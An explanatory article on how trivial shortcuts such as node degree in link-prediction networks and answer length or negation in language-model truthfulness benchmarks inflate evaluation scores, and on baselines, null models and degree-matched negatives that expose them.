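# Detecting when AI evaluation success comes from trivial structural shortcuts

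## Shortcuts, baselines and null models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems or statistical methods. People normally treat a high score as evidence of an ability. For example, if a program answers most of the questions in a reasoning test correctly, they conclude that it can reason. That conclusion may be wrong if the test contains a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer without requiring the ability the test was designed to measure. A program that relies on a shortcut can score well even if it lacks that ability.

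Researchers in network biology and language model evaluation have dealt with this problem at length. Network biologists try to predict unrecorded links among proteins, genes and drugs. The best-known shortcut in this task is the number of links each protein or gene already has, which is easy to measure. Language model evaluations, including tests for truthfulness and deception, have messier shortcuts, such as the length of an answer or the presence of the word "not".

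### What a score is evidence for

A shortcut damages construct validity, psychologists' term for how well a score supports a claim about the ability behind it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured what users want.

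A program can score well at recognising cows in photographs by recognising grass, because most cows in photographs stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that did this and then failed on a cow at the beach. Holding back some of the photographs for the test, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not help, because the cows in those photographs stand on grass too. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes the same point about text length. When researchers split one dataset in two, the shortcut is equally present in both parts.

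The 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues grouped older observations from psychology, education and machine learning under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a rule a model has learned that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. It calls the feature the rule relies on a "shortcut opportunity". Below, "shortcut" means the feature, and whether a particular model relies on it is a separate question.

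A confound is a property that varies with what a test measures, so a high score could reflect either one. Pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, which makes the hospital a confound in a collection of chest X-rays. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that used this confound as a shortcut. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess well from the local rate of pneumonia, but it did badly on scans from new hospitals.

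*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) separates contamination, where a question and its answer are online and a model may repeat them from memory, from shortcuts, where cues in the answer choices let a model guess the answer to a question it has not seen before.

### Networks and their hubs

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. In a protein interaction network, each node is a protein, and a link means that an experiment found two proteins binding to each other. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node with far more links than most others. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024) plots the degrees in several biomedical networks and finds that they are commonly lopsided, with most nodes having few links and a small share having a great many. *Emergence of power law distributions in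 protein-protein interaction networks through study bias* (Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues, 2024) merges 41,862 studies into one network of 17,865 human proteins and 471,693 interactions. Proteins in that network have about 53 links on average, and hubs with several hundred links each raise that average.

Part of the explanation is biological. Some proteins, such as chaperones, which help other proteins fold, interact with many others because of their function. Well-connected proteins may also gain links faster as they evolve. When a gene duplicates, the copy's protein at first keeps the original's partners, so each partner gains a link, and a protein that already has many partners is more likely to be one of them.

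The other part comes from how laboratories choose which proteins to study. In the most common experiments, a researcher picks a "bait" protein and looks for other proteins that bind to it. Researchers pick proteins involved in cancer far more often than obscure ones. Blumenthal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the number of times a protein had served as bait and its degree. They also simulated experiments in which no protein binds to any other, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,700 and each bait used as often as in real laboratories. The simulated network still had hubs, and its degrees followed the same kind of heavy-tailed distribution as those in real networks.

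So study bias alone could produce the pattern, but the simulation does not establish that it did. In the simulation, laboratories test every bait against every other protein, which real laboratories do not do. Some hubs are probably real. When the team counted only the links that proteins had gained without being the bait, chaperones stood out among the top hubs, as expected from their biology.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for a benchmark. Link prediction means distinguishing linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. A program that guesses that the node with the most links is connected to every other node will often be correct, as Zietz and colleagues point out, even though it makes the same guess for every possible partner.

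### AUROC in five numbers

Most results on networks, and many on language models, are reported as an AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In a hypothetical set of five protein pairs, two are linked and three are not. Each pair's score is the product of its two proteins' degrees. The linked pairs score 120 and 12, and the unlinked pairs score 30, 8 and 2. Comparing each linked pair with each unlinked pair gives six comparisons, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the linked pair scores higher. The score of 120 is higher than all three unlinked scores, and 12 is higher than 8 and 2 but lower than 30, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half, a convention that *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) states explicitly.

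The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold for a "yes" classification changes. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that the area equals the probability.

Plain accuracy would be close to useless for this task. Only about 0.3% of possible pairs in the merged protein network have a recorded link, so a program that always answers "not linked" is right about 99.7% of the time. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every pair the same score.

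AUROC has a weakness too, because it depends on the negatives, which are the unlinked pairs (or more generally the wrong cases) that a method must tell from the right ones. Replacing the unlinked pair that scored 30 with two obscure proteins whose degrees multiply to 3 raises the AUROC to 1, even though the predictor has not changed.

### Four controls and the question each answers

The most direct check on a suspected shortcut is a simple baseline, which shows how well the feature performs by itself. The degree products above are a degree-only baseline. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a baseline for TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. The current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Their classifier used six surface features of an answer, including its length, hedging and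 number of negative words, without the questions. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 50% and 0.5 for guessing.

The classifier learned from the benchmark's own labelled answers, so 68.9% measures how well the cues predict the answers, not how much a language model tested without seeing those answers would gain from them. Negation, the strongest cue, is also partly legitimate, because "No" is often the correct way to begin answering a question that presupposes a myth. Namjoo and colleagues concede this, but reply that a general test of truthfulness should still not reveal so much about its answers through such cues.

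A baseline replaces the elaborate method with a crude one. A null model keeps the method but runs it on randomised data that preserves one chosen property and destroys the rest, so any remaining score must come from that property. For networks, the usual procedure swaps the ends of links at random, so that every node keeps its number of links (its degree) but loses its partners. According to Zietz and colleagues, a method that predicts links equally well in the real and shuffled networks relies on information that the shuffling preserved, here degree, while one that does better on the real network probably uses other information too.

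Matching means giving the shortcut feature the same distribution in both classes and measuring the performance that remains. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same placement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. In link prediction, the equivalent is to choose unlinked pairs of nodes whose degrees are distributed like those of the linked pairs.

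Matching usually requires discarding data. Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that most strengthened their six cues until the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.528, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Those pairs could still contain a seventh cue that nobody thought of.

Incremental value is how much a signal improves prediction beyond what simple features already achieve. In MedHallu, a set of true and invented medical answers, Namjoo and colleagues found that word count alone reaches an AUROC of 0.710 and all six surface features together reach 0.821. The other five add 0.111, so correcting for length alone would leave much of the leak in place. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It tests whether a model's score on a commonsense test predicts its performance on related tasks better than its size and its scores on unrelated tests already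 do. The commonsense score improved prediction for a couple of the tasks, but results for the others were mixed.

Comparing a method's score with a baseline's does not show whether the method relies on the same shortcut. Suppose degree alone scores 0.80 and an elaborate method scores 0.75. The method may still be right about the pairs that degree gets wrong, in which case combining the two would beat either alone. Sometimes a method scores just above the baseline only because it uses the same feature slightly better.

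### Weak and strong null models

The explanations a null model can rule out depend on which features of the data it preserves. *Dynamic core-periphery structure of information sharing networks in entorhinal cortex and hippocampus*, a study of brain recordings, applied three null models to the same data. The loosest kept only the number of nodes and links, a stricter one kept every node's degree, and the strictest kept each node's neighbours and shuffled only the link strengths. A finding that differs from the loosest model may still be explained by degree alone.

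*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses a toy brain network to show how the choice of null model can decide the result. The network's "controllable core", a group of regions that little stimulation can activate, measured 3.02 in the data. This was statistically significant against a weak null model with a typical value of 2.72 (p < 0.01), but not against a stronger one that also kept the network's known clusters and had a typical value of 3.00 (p = 0.36). The article found that 56% of the network-neuroscience studies it evaluated had at least one test against a weak null model. It gives a rough extrapolation of more than three thousand such papers in a decade, but does not claim that all of their main conclusions are invalid.

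A null model is strong if it preserves the known feature that could explain the result, so its strength depends on the result being tested. The weak null model in that example preserved degree, which would have been enough if degree had been the suspected explanation. A stricter null model is not always better, since one that preserved everything would just be the original data.

Some papers on language models use "null model" in a second sense. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) use it for a system that gives the same response whatever the instruction, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses it the same way. From here on, "null model" always means randomised data, and "trivial agent" means a program that does nothing or always does the same thing.

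### What a test permits and what a model does

All of this can show that a test permits a shortcut, but showing that a given model uses it requires separate evidence, because models often don't use the shortcuts available to them.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained two copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. One copy never received the premises. It still reached 70% accuracy, about twice what guessing would give, while the copy with both sentences reached 91%. Researchers call a model trained on only part of the input a partial-input baseline. Its 70% accuracy is not enough to conclude that the full model also relied mostly on cues in the hypotheses.

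To test whether a model relied on cues in the hypothesis, Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises by hand so that the right answer changed but the hypothesis stayed the same. A model relying on those cues would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "true". They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs".

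The reassurance does not extend to every model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the check by swapping in a premise from an unrelated example, and found across ten datasets that reliance on the shortcut varied mainly with the data. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swapped part as its prompt included more worked examples, even as its test accuracy rose. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) compared 44 language models on questions that a simple word-counting classifier got right and questions it got wrong. Some models did better on the first group, but not consistently, and the team calls its evidence inconclusive.

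Shortcuts can also inflate the benchmark scores of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to detect a property such as deception. In HaluEval, a common set of true and invented answers, people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, which are also much longer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that always choosing the shortest answer scores 95.9 out of 100 on HaluEval, and that a classifier given only the answers' words reaches an AUROC of 0.966. A probe that did well on HaluEval could have detected truth, length or authorship, so the study excludes the benchmark.

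## Link prediction on ninety graphs

Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, compared 26 link-prediction methods on 90 graphs (networks). The degree-only baseline, which multiplies the two nodes' degrees, ranked 13th. The team traced this result to how the standard benchmark picks its test pairs, changed that step, and ranked the methods again. The detailed figures come from the May 2024 preprint. The abstract of the version published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICML keeps the same conclusions.

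### How the benchmark picks its pairs

In the standard benchmark, a researcher hides a random share of a network's links, a quarter of them in this study. These hidden links are the positives. The researcher then forms an equal number of unlinked pairs by picking nodes at random, and these are the negatives. The researcher gives the method under test only the remaining links, has it score every positive and negative pair, and computes an AUROC from the scores.

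Both draws are random, but they draw from different lists. The negatives come from a list of nodes, where each node appears once. The positives come from a list of links, where a node with ten links appears ten times. If p(k) is the share of nodes that have degree k, and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, then nodes of degree k make up this share of all link ends:

k · p(k) / ⟨k⟩

Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. The team checked the formula on an artificial network with 100,000 nodes and a million links. The degrees of nodes in linked pairs closely followed k·p(k)/⟨k⟩, and those in unlinked pairs followed p(k).

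A network of five nodes shows the consequence. Node H links to A, B, C and D, and A also links to B. The degrees are 4 for H, 2 for A and B, and 1 for C and D, so the average is 2. A node picked at random is H one time in five, but a random end of a random link is H with probability 4 × (1/5) / 2, or two times in five.

The degree products separate the two groups completely. Among the linked pairs, HA and HB score 8, while HC, HD and AB score 4. Among the unlinked pairs, AC, AD, BC and BD score 2 and CD scores 1. Every link beats every non-link, so the AUROC is 1. (These degrees count all five links. A real benchmark counts degrees after hiding the test links, but hiding even one would distort a network this small.)

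### What degree alone should score

Aiyappa and colleagues calculated how well the degree-only baseline should do on a network whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation for skewed data. In such a network, the logarithm of a node's degree, ln k, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A larger σ means more unequal degrees.

The log-degree of a randomly picked node is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Picking the node at the end of a random link instead weights each node by its degree k. This size-biased sampling raises the mean log-degree to μ + σ² and leaves the distribution normal with variance σ².

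The logarithm of a degree product is the sum of two log-degrees. If the degrees at the two ends are independent, the means and variances simply add:

- for an unlinked pair, the log-score has mean 2μ and variance 2σ²;
- for a linked pair, it has mean 2μ + 2σ² and variance 2σ².

The AUROC is the probability that the linked pair's log-score is the larger one. The difference between the two is again normal, with mean 2σ² and variance 4σ², so its standard deviation is 2σ. The probability that it is above zero is

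AUROC = Φ(2σ² / 2σ) = Φ(σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Aiyappa and colleagues leave their answer as an integral, 1 − ∫ φ(z) Φ(z − √2·σ) dz, where φ is the standard normal density. The two expressions are equal. The integral is the probability that one standard normal variable falls at least √2·σ below another, and since the difference between two such variables has standard deviation √2, that probability is Φ(−σ).

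The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.69 for σ = 0.5, 0.84 for σ = 1, and 0.98 for σ = 2. It does not depend on the mean μ, so only the inequality of the degrees matters. That inequality grows quickly with σ. The node at the end of a random link has on average 2.7 times the degree of a random node at σ = 1, and about 55 times at σ = 2.

Real networks do not meet the assumptions exactly. Their degrees are only roughly log-normal, and in many of them hubs tend to link to other hubs more or less often than chance would predict, so the degrees at the two ends of a link are not independent. The team still found that the predicted curve tracked the baseline's measured scores across the 90 graphs, and that this dependence made little difference.

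### Twenty-six methods

Seven of the methods score a pair of nodes directly from the links around them, for example by counting shared neighbours. Thirteen are embeddings, which turn each node into a list of numbers so that related nodes get similar lists. Two are statistical models of how networks form, and four are graph neural networks, which compute a description of each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. The team ran each method five times on each graph.

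The degree-only baseline, which network scientists call preferential attachment, averaged an AUROC of 0.83. The formula gives about the same value for a log-normal network with σ = 0.95. The baseline did better as degrees became more unequal, and on the most unequal graphs it beat most of the other methods. The abstract's phrase "nearly optimal performance" fits the baseline's results on those graphs better than its average.

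The baseline's 13th place shows how much degree helps on the benchmark, but not whether the methods ranked near it relied on degree. The team had to remove this shortcut from the test to find out how well the other methods could do without it.

### Matching the unlinked pairs

Their correction changes only the negatives. The program makes a list in which a node with k links appears k times, then draws two entries at random. It keeps the pair if the two nodes are different and unlinked and the pair is not already in the set. It repeats this until there are as many negatives as positives. Hubs then appear in the unlinked pairs about as often as in the linked ones, so the negatives are degree-matched. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* uses a related method that gives each drug or protein about as many negative pairs as positive ones.

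With the corrected negatives, the degree-only baseline's score fell from 0.83 to 0.54, and its rank fell from 13th to last. On average across the graphs, about 86% of the methods beat it, up from 46%. Some methods changed rank dramatically, while others hardly moved. For example, a graph neural network called GAT and a random-walk method called LRW were among the best with both sets of negatives.

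| Method | How it scores a pair | Rank, standard | Rank, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-only baseline | Product of the two degrees | 13 | 26 |
| LPI | Number of short paths between the nodes | 2 | 10 |
| GIN | Graph neural network that sums over neighbours | 9 | 20 |
| GCN | Graph neural network that scales neighbours' contributions by degree | 14 | 2 |
| node2vec | Embedding learned from random walks | 17 | 5 |
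| DeepWalk | Embedding learned from random walks | 21 | 7 |
| EigenMap | Embedding that keeps linked nodes close together | 20 | 12 |

Judging by the formulas, node degree may explain some of these moves. LPI counts short paths between two nodes and GIN sums over neighbours. Both quantities grow with degree, which would help these methods on the standard version. GCN divides out much of that effect. Whatever the reason, a researcher choosing between GIN and GCN would have chosen differently depending on how the benchmark drew its negatives.

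Degree matching only works if high-degree nodes have unlinked nodes to pair with, and in the five-node network H is linked to every other node. The corrected list contains H four times, A and B twice each, and C and D once each, so the program draws H often but has to reject every pair that contains it. The only possible negatives are the same five pairs as before, with products of 1 and 2. Every link still scores at least 4, so the AUROC stays at 1.

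The five-node network lacks what statisticians call overlap, which requires every combination of degrees found among linked pairs to also occur among unlinked pairs. No unlinked pair includes a node of degree 4, so H's links have no match. AB has no match either, because A and B are the only nodes of degree 2. No sampling scheme can fix this. An evaluator can leave unmatched links out of the test and limit the conclusion to the rest, but in this network that would exclude every link.

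A mild version of the same problem probably explains why the baseline scored 0.54 on the 90 graphs instead of 0.50. The corrected program often draws pairs of hubs, but it rejects these pairs more often than others because two hubs are more likely to be linked already. The remaining negatives therefore have slightly lower degrees than the positives.

### Is the corrected ranking more useful?

To check which of the two rankings was better, Aiyappa and colleagues compared both with a recommendation task, which is closer to practical use. Each method suggests 50 new partners for every node, as a social network might suggest friends. The score for each node is either the share of the 50 suggestions that were right or the share of the node's hidden links that the suggestions included, whichever is higher. Using the higher share avoids penalising nodes with few hidden links, since at most 4% of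 the suggestions can be right for a node with only two.

They then measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of methods matched the recommendation task's ranking, with most of the weight on the top places. The corrected benchmark matched better than the standard one, even when they changed the number of suggestions or the weighting. This is good evidence for anyone who wants to recommend partners to every node. But the recommendation score counts each node once, however many links it has. A score that counted each link once would give hubs more weight, and the corrected benchmark might not match it as well.

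The choice of negatives also affects training. A graph neural network often learns by scoring linked pairs of nodes above sampled unlinked pairs. If the nodes in the unlinked pairs mostly have low degrees, the network can reduce its error just by learning which nodes are hubs. Aiyappa and colleagues report that networks trained with degree-matched negatives overfitted less to degree and learned more about communities, which are groups of nodes with many links to each other.

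*Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance* describes a similar effect in a network of synthetic lethal genes, pairs of genes where losing both kills a cell but losing either one does not. Across seven embedding methods, measured performance was consistently higher with randomly drawn negatives than with degree-aware ones. For one method, the Matthews correlation, a measure of classification quality where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 with random negatives and 0.26 with degree-aware ones. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse classifier, because the study found that degree bias affects evaluation as well as training.

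### Eight more networks

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, repeated the correction on eight networks, ranging in size from 105 books about politics to 7,066 people in Wikipedia votes. They kept the hidden links and the scoring methods fixed and changed only the negatives. The degree-only baseline averaged 0.774 with every unlinked pair as a negative and 0.773 with a random sample of them, so the sample size made almost no difference. The average fell to 0.508 with degree-matched negatives.

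They also tested resource allocation, an old and simple method that adds up a pair's shared neighbours and gives less weight to neighbours with many links. Its average fell from 0.922 to 0.853, but the drop varied widely between networks. It fell only from 0.993 to 0.984 on a Facebook network, but from 0.920 to 0.688 on the Wikipedia network. Degree alone had scored 0.933 there, higher than resource allocation. A researcher who saw only the standard scores would have thought that resource allocation worked about as well on the Wikipedia network as on most of the others.

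Zhang and Zhao modified seven simple methods, including resource allocation, by adding a measure of each node's importance in the network. On the standard benchmark, all seven modified versions beat the originals, by 0.001 to 0.009 on average. With degree-matched negatives, six of the seven did worse than the originals, and modified resource allocation did worse than the plain version on all eight networks. Gains of that size are common in papers on new methods, and here they depended on how the benchmark drew its negatives.

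This doesn't necessarily mean the improved methods failed. Hubs are more likely to have unrecorded links, so degree is a legitimate predictor, but the corrected test can penalize methods for using it. The ideal score in any AUROC test is the ratio of how often a pair appears among the positives to how often it appears among the negatives. With random negatives in a sparse network, that ratio ranks pairs by the probability of a link. With degree-matched negatives, hubs also appear more often among the negatives, so the ideal score is the probability of a link divided by the product of the two nodes' degrees. A method that gave the exact probability of every link could therefore score lower than one that ignored degree.

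The reversal shows that the improved methods' advantage came from information related to degree, which the baseline could have supplied on its own. It does not prove that these methods are worse at finding links. An evaluation should use negatives that resemble the real candidates to estimate how many missing links a method will find, and matched negatives to measure what the method has learned beyond degree.

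### A dark-web graph

The third check comes from a network where degree is unusually predictive. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (Novák, Rečka and colleagues, 2026) studies 383 websites on Tor, a network that hides where sites and visitors are, and the 2,067 links between them. Two groups of directory sites account for 94.8% of the links. Three-quarters of the sites don't link to any other site.

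Because these links have a direction, the degree-only baseline multiplies the number of links out of the first site by the number into the second. With random negatives it reached an AUROC of 0.976, since most random pairs start at a site that has no outgoing links and so score zero.

A version of Aiyappa and colleagues' sampling, adapted to directed links, lowered the baseline to 0.665, which is still well above chance. Novák and colleagues then matched more tightly by keeping the first site of each hidden link and replacing the second with an unlinked site whose number of incoming links was as close as possible. This lowered the baseline to 0.550. They also measured the distance between the degrees of linked and unlinked pairs on a logarithmic scale. For the first site, it fell from 3.15 with random negatives to 0.41 with the adapted correction and to zero with the tighter matching. For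 the second site, it fell from 0.95 to 0.24 to 0.13. Benchmarks described as "degree-corrected" can therefore differ in how much of the shortcut remains, so the degree-only score needs to be reported with them.

The overlap condition was a problem here too, because some directories linked to so many sites that they ran out of unlinked ones. The team had to fill about 13% of the training negatives by the looser method. All the test negatives kept the original first site.

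Some methods still did well after the tighter matching. Two graph autoencoders, neural networks that compress each site into a few numbers and rebuild the links from them, scored 0.899 and 0.906, while a simple regression on links and page text scored 0.672. Most of the autoencoders' success seems to come from the text, since one that used only page content scored 0.907 and one that used only the network's structure scored 0.769. The result also depends partly on links from directories. For links from other sites, the two autoencoders scored 0.788 and 0.779, with only 6 to 26 hidden links in each test. The repeated tests all used one crawl of one part of the web, so they do not show how the methods would do on another.

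### Ranking metrics and harder negatives

Researchers had criticised the standard benchmark well before 2024 and had arguably already fixed the problem. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) notes that several studies consider AUROC a poor metric for link prediction and that some recent work instead reports ranking metrics, which are based on each hidden link's position in a ranked list of candidates. Hits@10 is the share of hidden links that rank in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each hidden link's position, so a link in fourth place contributes 0.25. The paper also describes random negatives as too easy and proposes choosing harder ones using simple link-prediction scores.

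Ranking metrics weaken the degree shortcut but do not remove it. When a method ranks possible partners for one fixed node, the fixed node's degree is the same for every candidate, so it cannot help. The candidates' degrees still can, because true partners are size-biased and the other candidates are not. In the log-normal calculation with one end instead of two, the difference in log-degree has mean σ² and variance 2σ², so the chance that a true partner has a higher degree than a random candidate is Φ(σ/√2). This is 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92 for σ = 0.5, 1 and 2, compared with 0.69, 0.84 and 0.98 when both ends help.

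The dark-web study supports this. Novák and colleagues ranked the true target of each hidden link against all other possible targets. The degree-only baseline had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.164, about twice the 0.081 of the regression that had clearly beaten it under degree matching. The two autoencoders did better, at 0.201 and 0.214. Those averages weight every link equally, so the directories dominate them. When every linking site counted equally, the autoencoders scored 0.145 and 0.152 and the baseline scored 0.147. *Degree-Related Bias in Link Prediction* (2022) reached a related conclusion through theoretical analysis, finding that many metrics for recommender systems have a built-in degree bias, even for a recommender with random starting values.

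One result supports the critics of AUROC. Zhang and Zhao also measured precision at the top of the list, the share of real links among a method's highest-scoring pairs. Their improved version of resource allocation had slightly lower precision than the original on seven of the eight networks, even with ordinary negatives. A researcher who looked at precision would have doubted the improvement even without using degree matching.

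Harder negatives can make the shortcut stronger. In an early round of tests, Novák and colleagues tried negatives chosen to be hard by network structure and others chosen by page content. The degree-only baseline scored 0.978 with random negatives, 0.985 with the structure-based ones and 0.989 with the content-based ones. Two sites can cover the same subject and still be easy to tell apart from a linked pair, because the first site never links to any other. The content-based negatives were harder for the regression that used page content, links and degree, whose score fell from 0.967 to 0.914.

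*Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* proposed a different scheme for choosing negatives, which may control degree better. Running the degree-only baseline with that scheme would test this, and takes one multiplication per pair.

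## Measuring the effect of degree in biomedical networks

Degree-matched negatives remove most of the degree shortcut from a link prediction test, but they do not show how much of a method's ordinary score came from degree. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) measured this for networks of genes, drugs, diseases and proteins. They shuffled the links instead of changing the test pairs, kept every node's degree the same, and checked how well the shuffled networks could still predict the real links.

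### Swapping links

The shuffling uses an algorithm called XSwap, which the team extended to more kinds of network. XSwap picks two links at random, say one from a to b and one from c to d, and exchanges their ends, so that a links to d and c links to b. Each of the four nodes keeps the same number of links but is now linked to a different node. Repeating this many times is called degree-preserving rewiring.

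The program rejects a swap if a already links to d, because it would create a duplicate link, and merging the duplicates would lower the degrees of both nodes. It also rejects swaps that link a node to itself or that create links in both directions between two nodes, unless the researcher allows them.

The five-node network from the previous section, in which H links to A, B, C and D and A links to B, has no valid swap. Exchanging the ends of HC and AB, for example, would give HB and AC, but H already links to B. Only one network has these degrees, so the degrees determine every link, which is why the degree-only baseline scored perfectly there regardless of which negatives were used.

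Larger networks usually allow many swaps, and a researcher has to run enough of them. Zietz and colleagues advise swapping until the share of original links left in the network stops falling. That share never reaches zero, and it stays higher in dense networks, where many swaps would duplicate an existing link.

### The edge prior

The edge prior of a pair of nodes is the share of rewired networks in which the two are linked. If a pair is linked in 30 of 1,000 rewired networks, its edge prior is 0.03. The team pooled pairs with the same degrees, which have the same chance of a link after rewiring, to get better estimates from fewer networks.

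Rewiring a large network hundreds of times is slow, so the team also looked for a formula. For a pair with degrees u and v in a network with m links, they use

P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²).

The two terms come from counting swaps. A swap creates a link between the two nodes if it picks one of the first node's u links and one of the second node's v links, which can happen in uv ways. It removes an existing link between them if it picks that link and another that involves neither node. There are m − u − v + 1 such other links, where the 1 is added because u and v both count the shared link. If the link appears and disappears at rates proportional to these counts, the pair is linked a fraction uv / (uv + m − u − v + 1) of the time.

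That simpler formula treats every pair as independent of the others, which is reasonable only for large, sparse networks. Zietz and colleagues found it was often inaccurate, and that replacing the sum in the denominator with the square root of the sum of squares worked much better. The counting argument leads to the simpler formula, so the evidence for the improved one is its fit to the rewired networks.

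In a network with 1,000 links, two nodes with degrees 50 and 20 have uv = 1,000 and m − u − v + 1 = 931, so P is about 0.73. The simpler formula gives 0.52. For two nodes with degrees 2 and 3, the terms are 6 and 996, and both formulas give about 0.006. Based on degree alone, P is therefore about 120 times as high for the two hubs as for the two low-degree nodes.

The edge prior is hardly better than the degree product at ranking pairs. The AUROCs of the edge prior, the formula and the product never differed by more than 0.027. The edge prior's advantage is that, unlike the degree product, it can be read as a calibrated probability. Among pairs with an edge prior of 0.3, close to 30% are linked.

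### Three tests of degree alone

The first two tests used the 20 networks in Hetionet that have at least 2,000 links. Hetionet is a collection of biomedical networks that record, for example, which drugs bind which proteins and which genes are associated with which diseases.

The first test used the edge prior computed from a complete network to predict that network's own links. The AUROC was 0.95 or higher in 17 of the 20 networks. The highest was 0.997, for the network linking drugs to the genes whose activity they reduce, and the lowest was 0.770, for the network linking diseases to the parts of the body they affect.

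Some of this success is probably trivial. The paper's supplement lists the same 20,945 genes for every gene network, including one with only 7,623 links between diseases and genes. Those links involve at most 7,623 genes, so nearly two-thirds of the genes have no links, and every pair containing one of them is an easy negative. If the test included all these pairs, a score based only on whether a gene has any links would reach an AUROC of about 0.82.

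The second test is closer to a normal benchmark. The team computed the edge prior from a random 70% of each network's links and used it to predict the remaining 30%. The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 networks. Hiding links at random barely changes which nodes are hubs, so the visible degrees still predict the hidden links well.

Real gaps in biomedical knowledge are not random, however. Known drug treatments, for example, are unlikely to be a random sample of all the treatments that would work. The third test therefore used degrees from one network to predict the links in another that covers the same kind of relationship.

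| Relationship | Source of the degrees | Links to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | STRING, a database that draws on published papers | Systematic laboratory screens | about 0.5 |
| Gene regulation | Published papers | Systematic experiments | 0.59 |
| Coauthorship of preprints | Papers before 2018 | Papers from 2018 on | 0.75 |

Degree was a strong predictor of protein interactions in STRING but useless for predicting those found by systematic screens. This is probably because degrees in STRING partly reflect how much researchers have studied each protein, while the screens tested proteins regardless of how well studied they were. Degree still helped predict coauthorship, which has no such bias because papers list all their authors.

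The systematic screens recorded 12,913 links among 3,916 proteins, while STRING has 364,743 links among 3,992. If the screens missed most real interactions, their degrees may be unreliable too. The third test covered only degree-based predictors, so it does not show that methods using specific links would have transferred better. Zietz and colleagues do expect that predictions based on biological properties may transfer better.

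### How much of a score is degree

The team then used rewiring to analyse five simple link-prediction features on STRING. Preferential attachment is the product of the two proteins' degrees. The Jaccard index is the number of neighbours the two proteins share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have between them. Resource allocation is the weighted count of shared neighbours from the previous section, and the Adamic/Adar index is a variant that discounts well-connected neighbours less. Random walk with restart estimates how often a random walker that keeps returning to one protein visits the other.

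The edge prior alone reached an AUROC of 0.797 on STRING. The team then computed each feature on the real network and on 100 rewired versions, and used both sets of values to predict the real links. Rewiring keeps each node's degree but changes most of its partners, so a feature computed on a rewired network can predict real links almost only through degree.

Preferential attachment depends only on degree, so it scored the same on the real and rewired networks. The other four features did better on the real network, so they capture more than degree. Adamic/Adar scored nearly as high as the edge prior on the rewired networks, so it captures nearly all of the effect of degree, but it scored much higher on the real network. The Jaccard index, which divides by the number of neighbours, scored below the edge prior on the rewired networks, so it captures less of the effect of degree.

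Suppose a feature scores 0.90 on the real network and 0.78 on rewired ones. The difference of 0.12 is what the specific links add beyond what degree contributes. The links alone could still score more than 0.62 (0.12 above chance), because they can carry some of the same information as degree.

A neural network can learn degree even if nobody supplies it as a feature. *KG-bench*, a drug-repurposing benchmark, reports that the nodes in true links had 58.2 links on average, compared with 14.7 for the others. The graph neural network GCN reached an AUROC of 0.82 without any information about the drugs or diseases, and its scores correlated with degree at 0.687. GAT's AUROC was 0.245, far below chance. Its scores correlated negatively with degree, so it had apparently learned the same pattern backwards.

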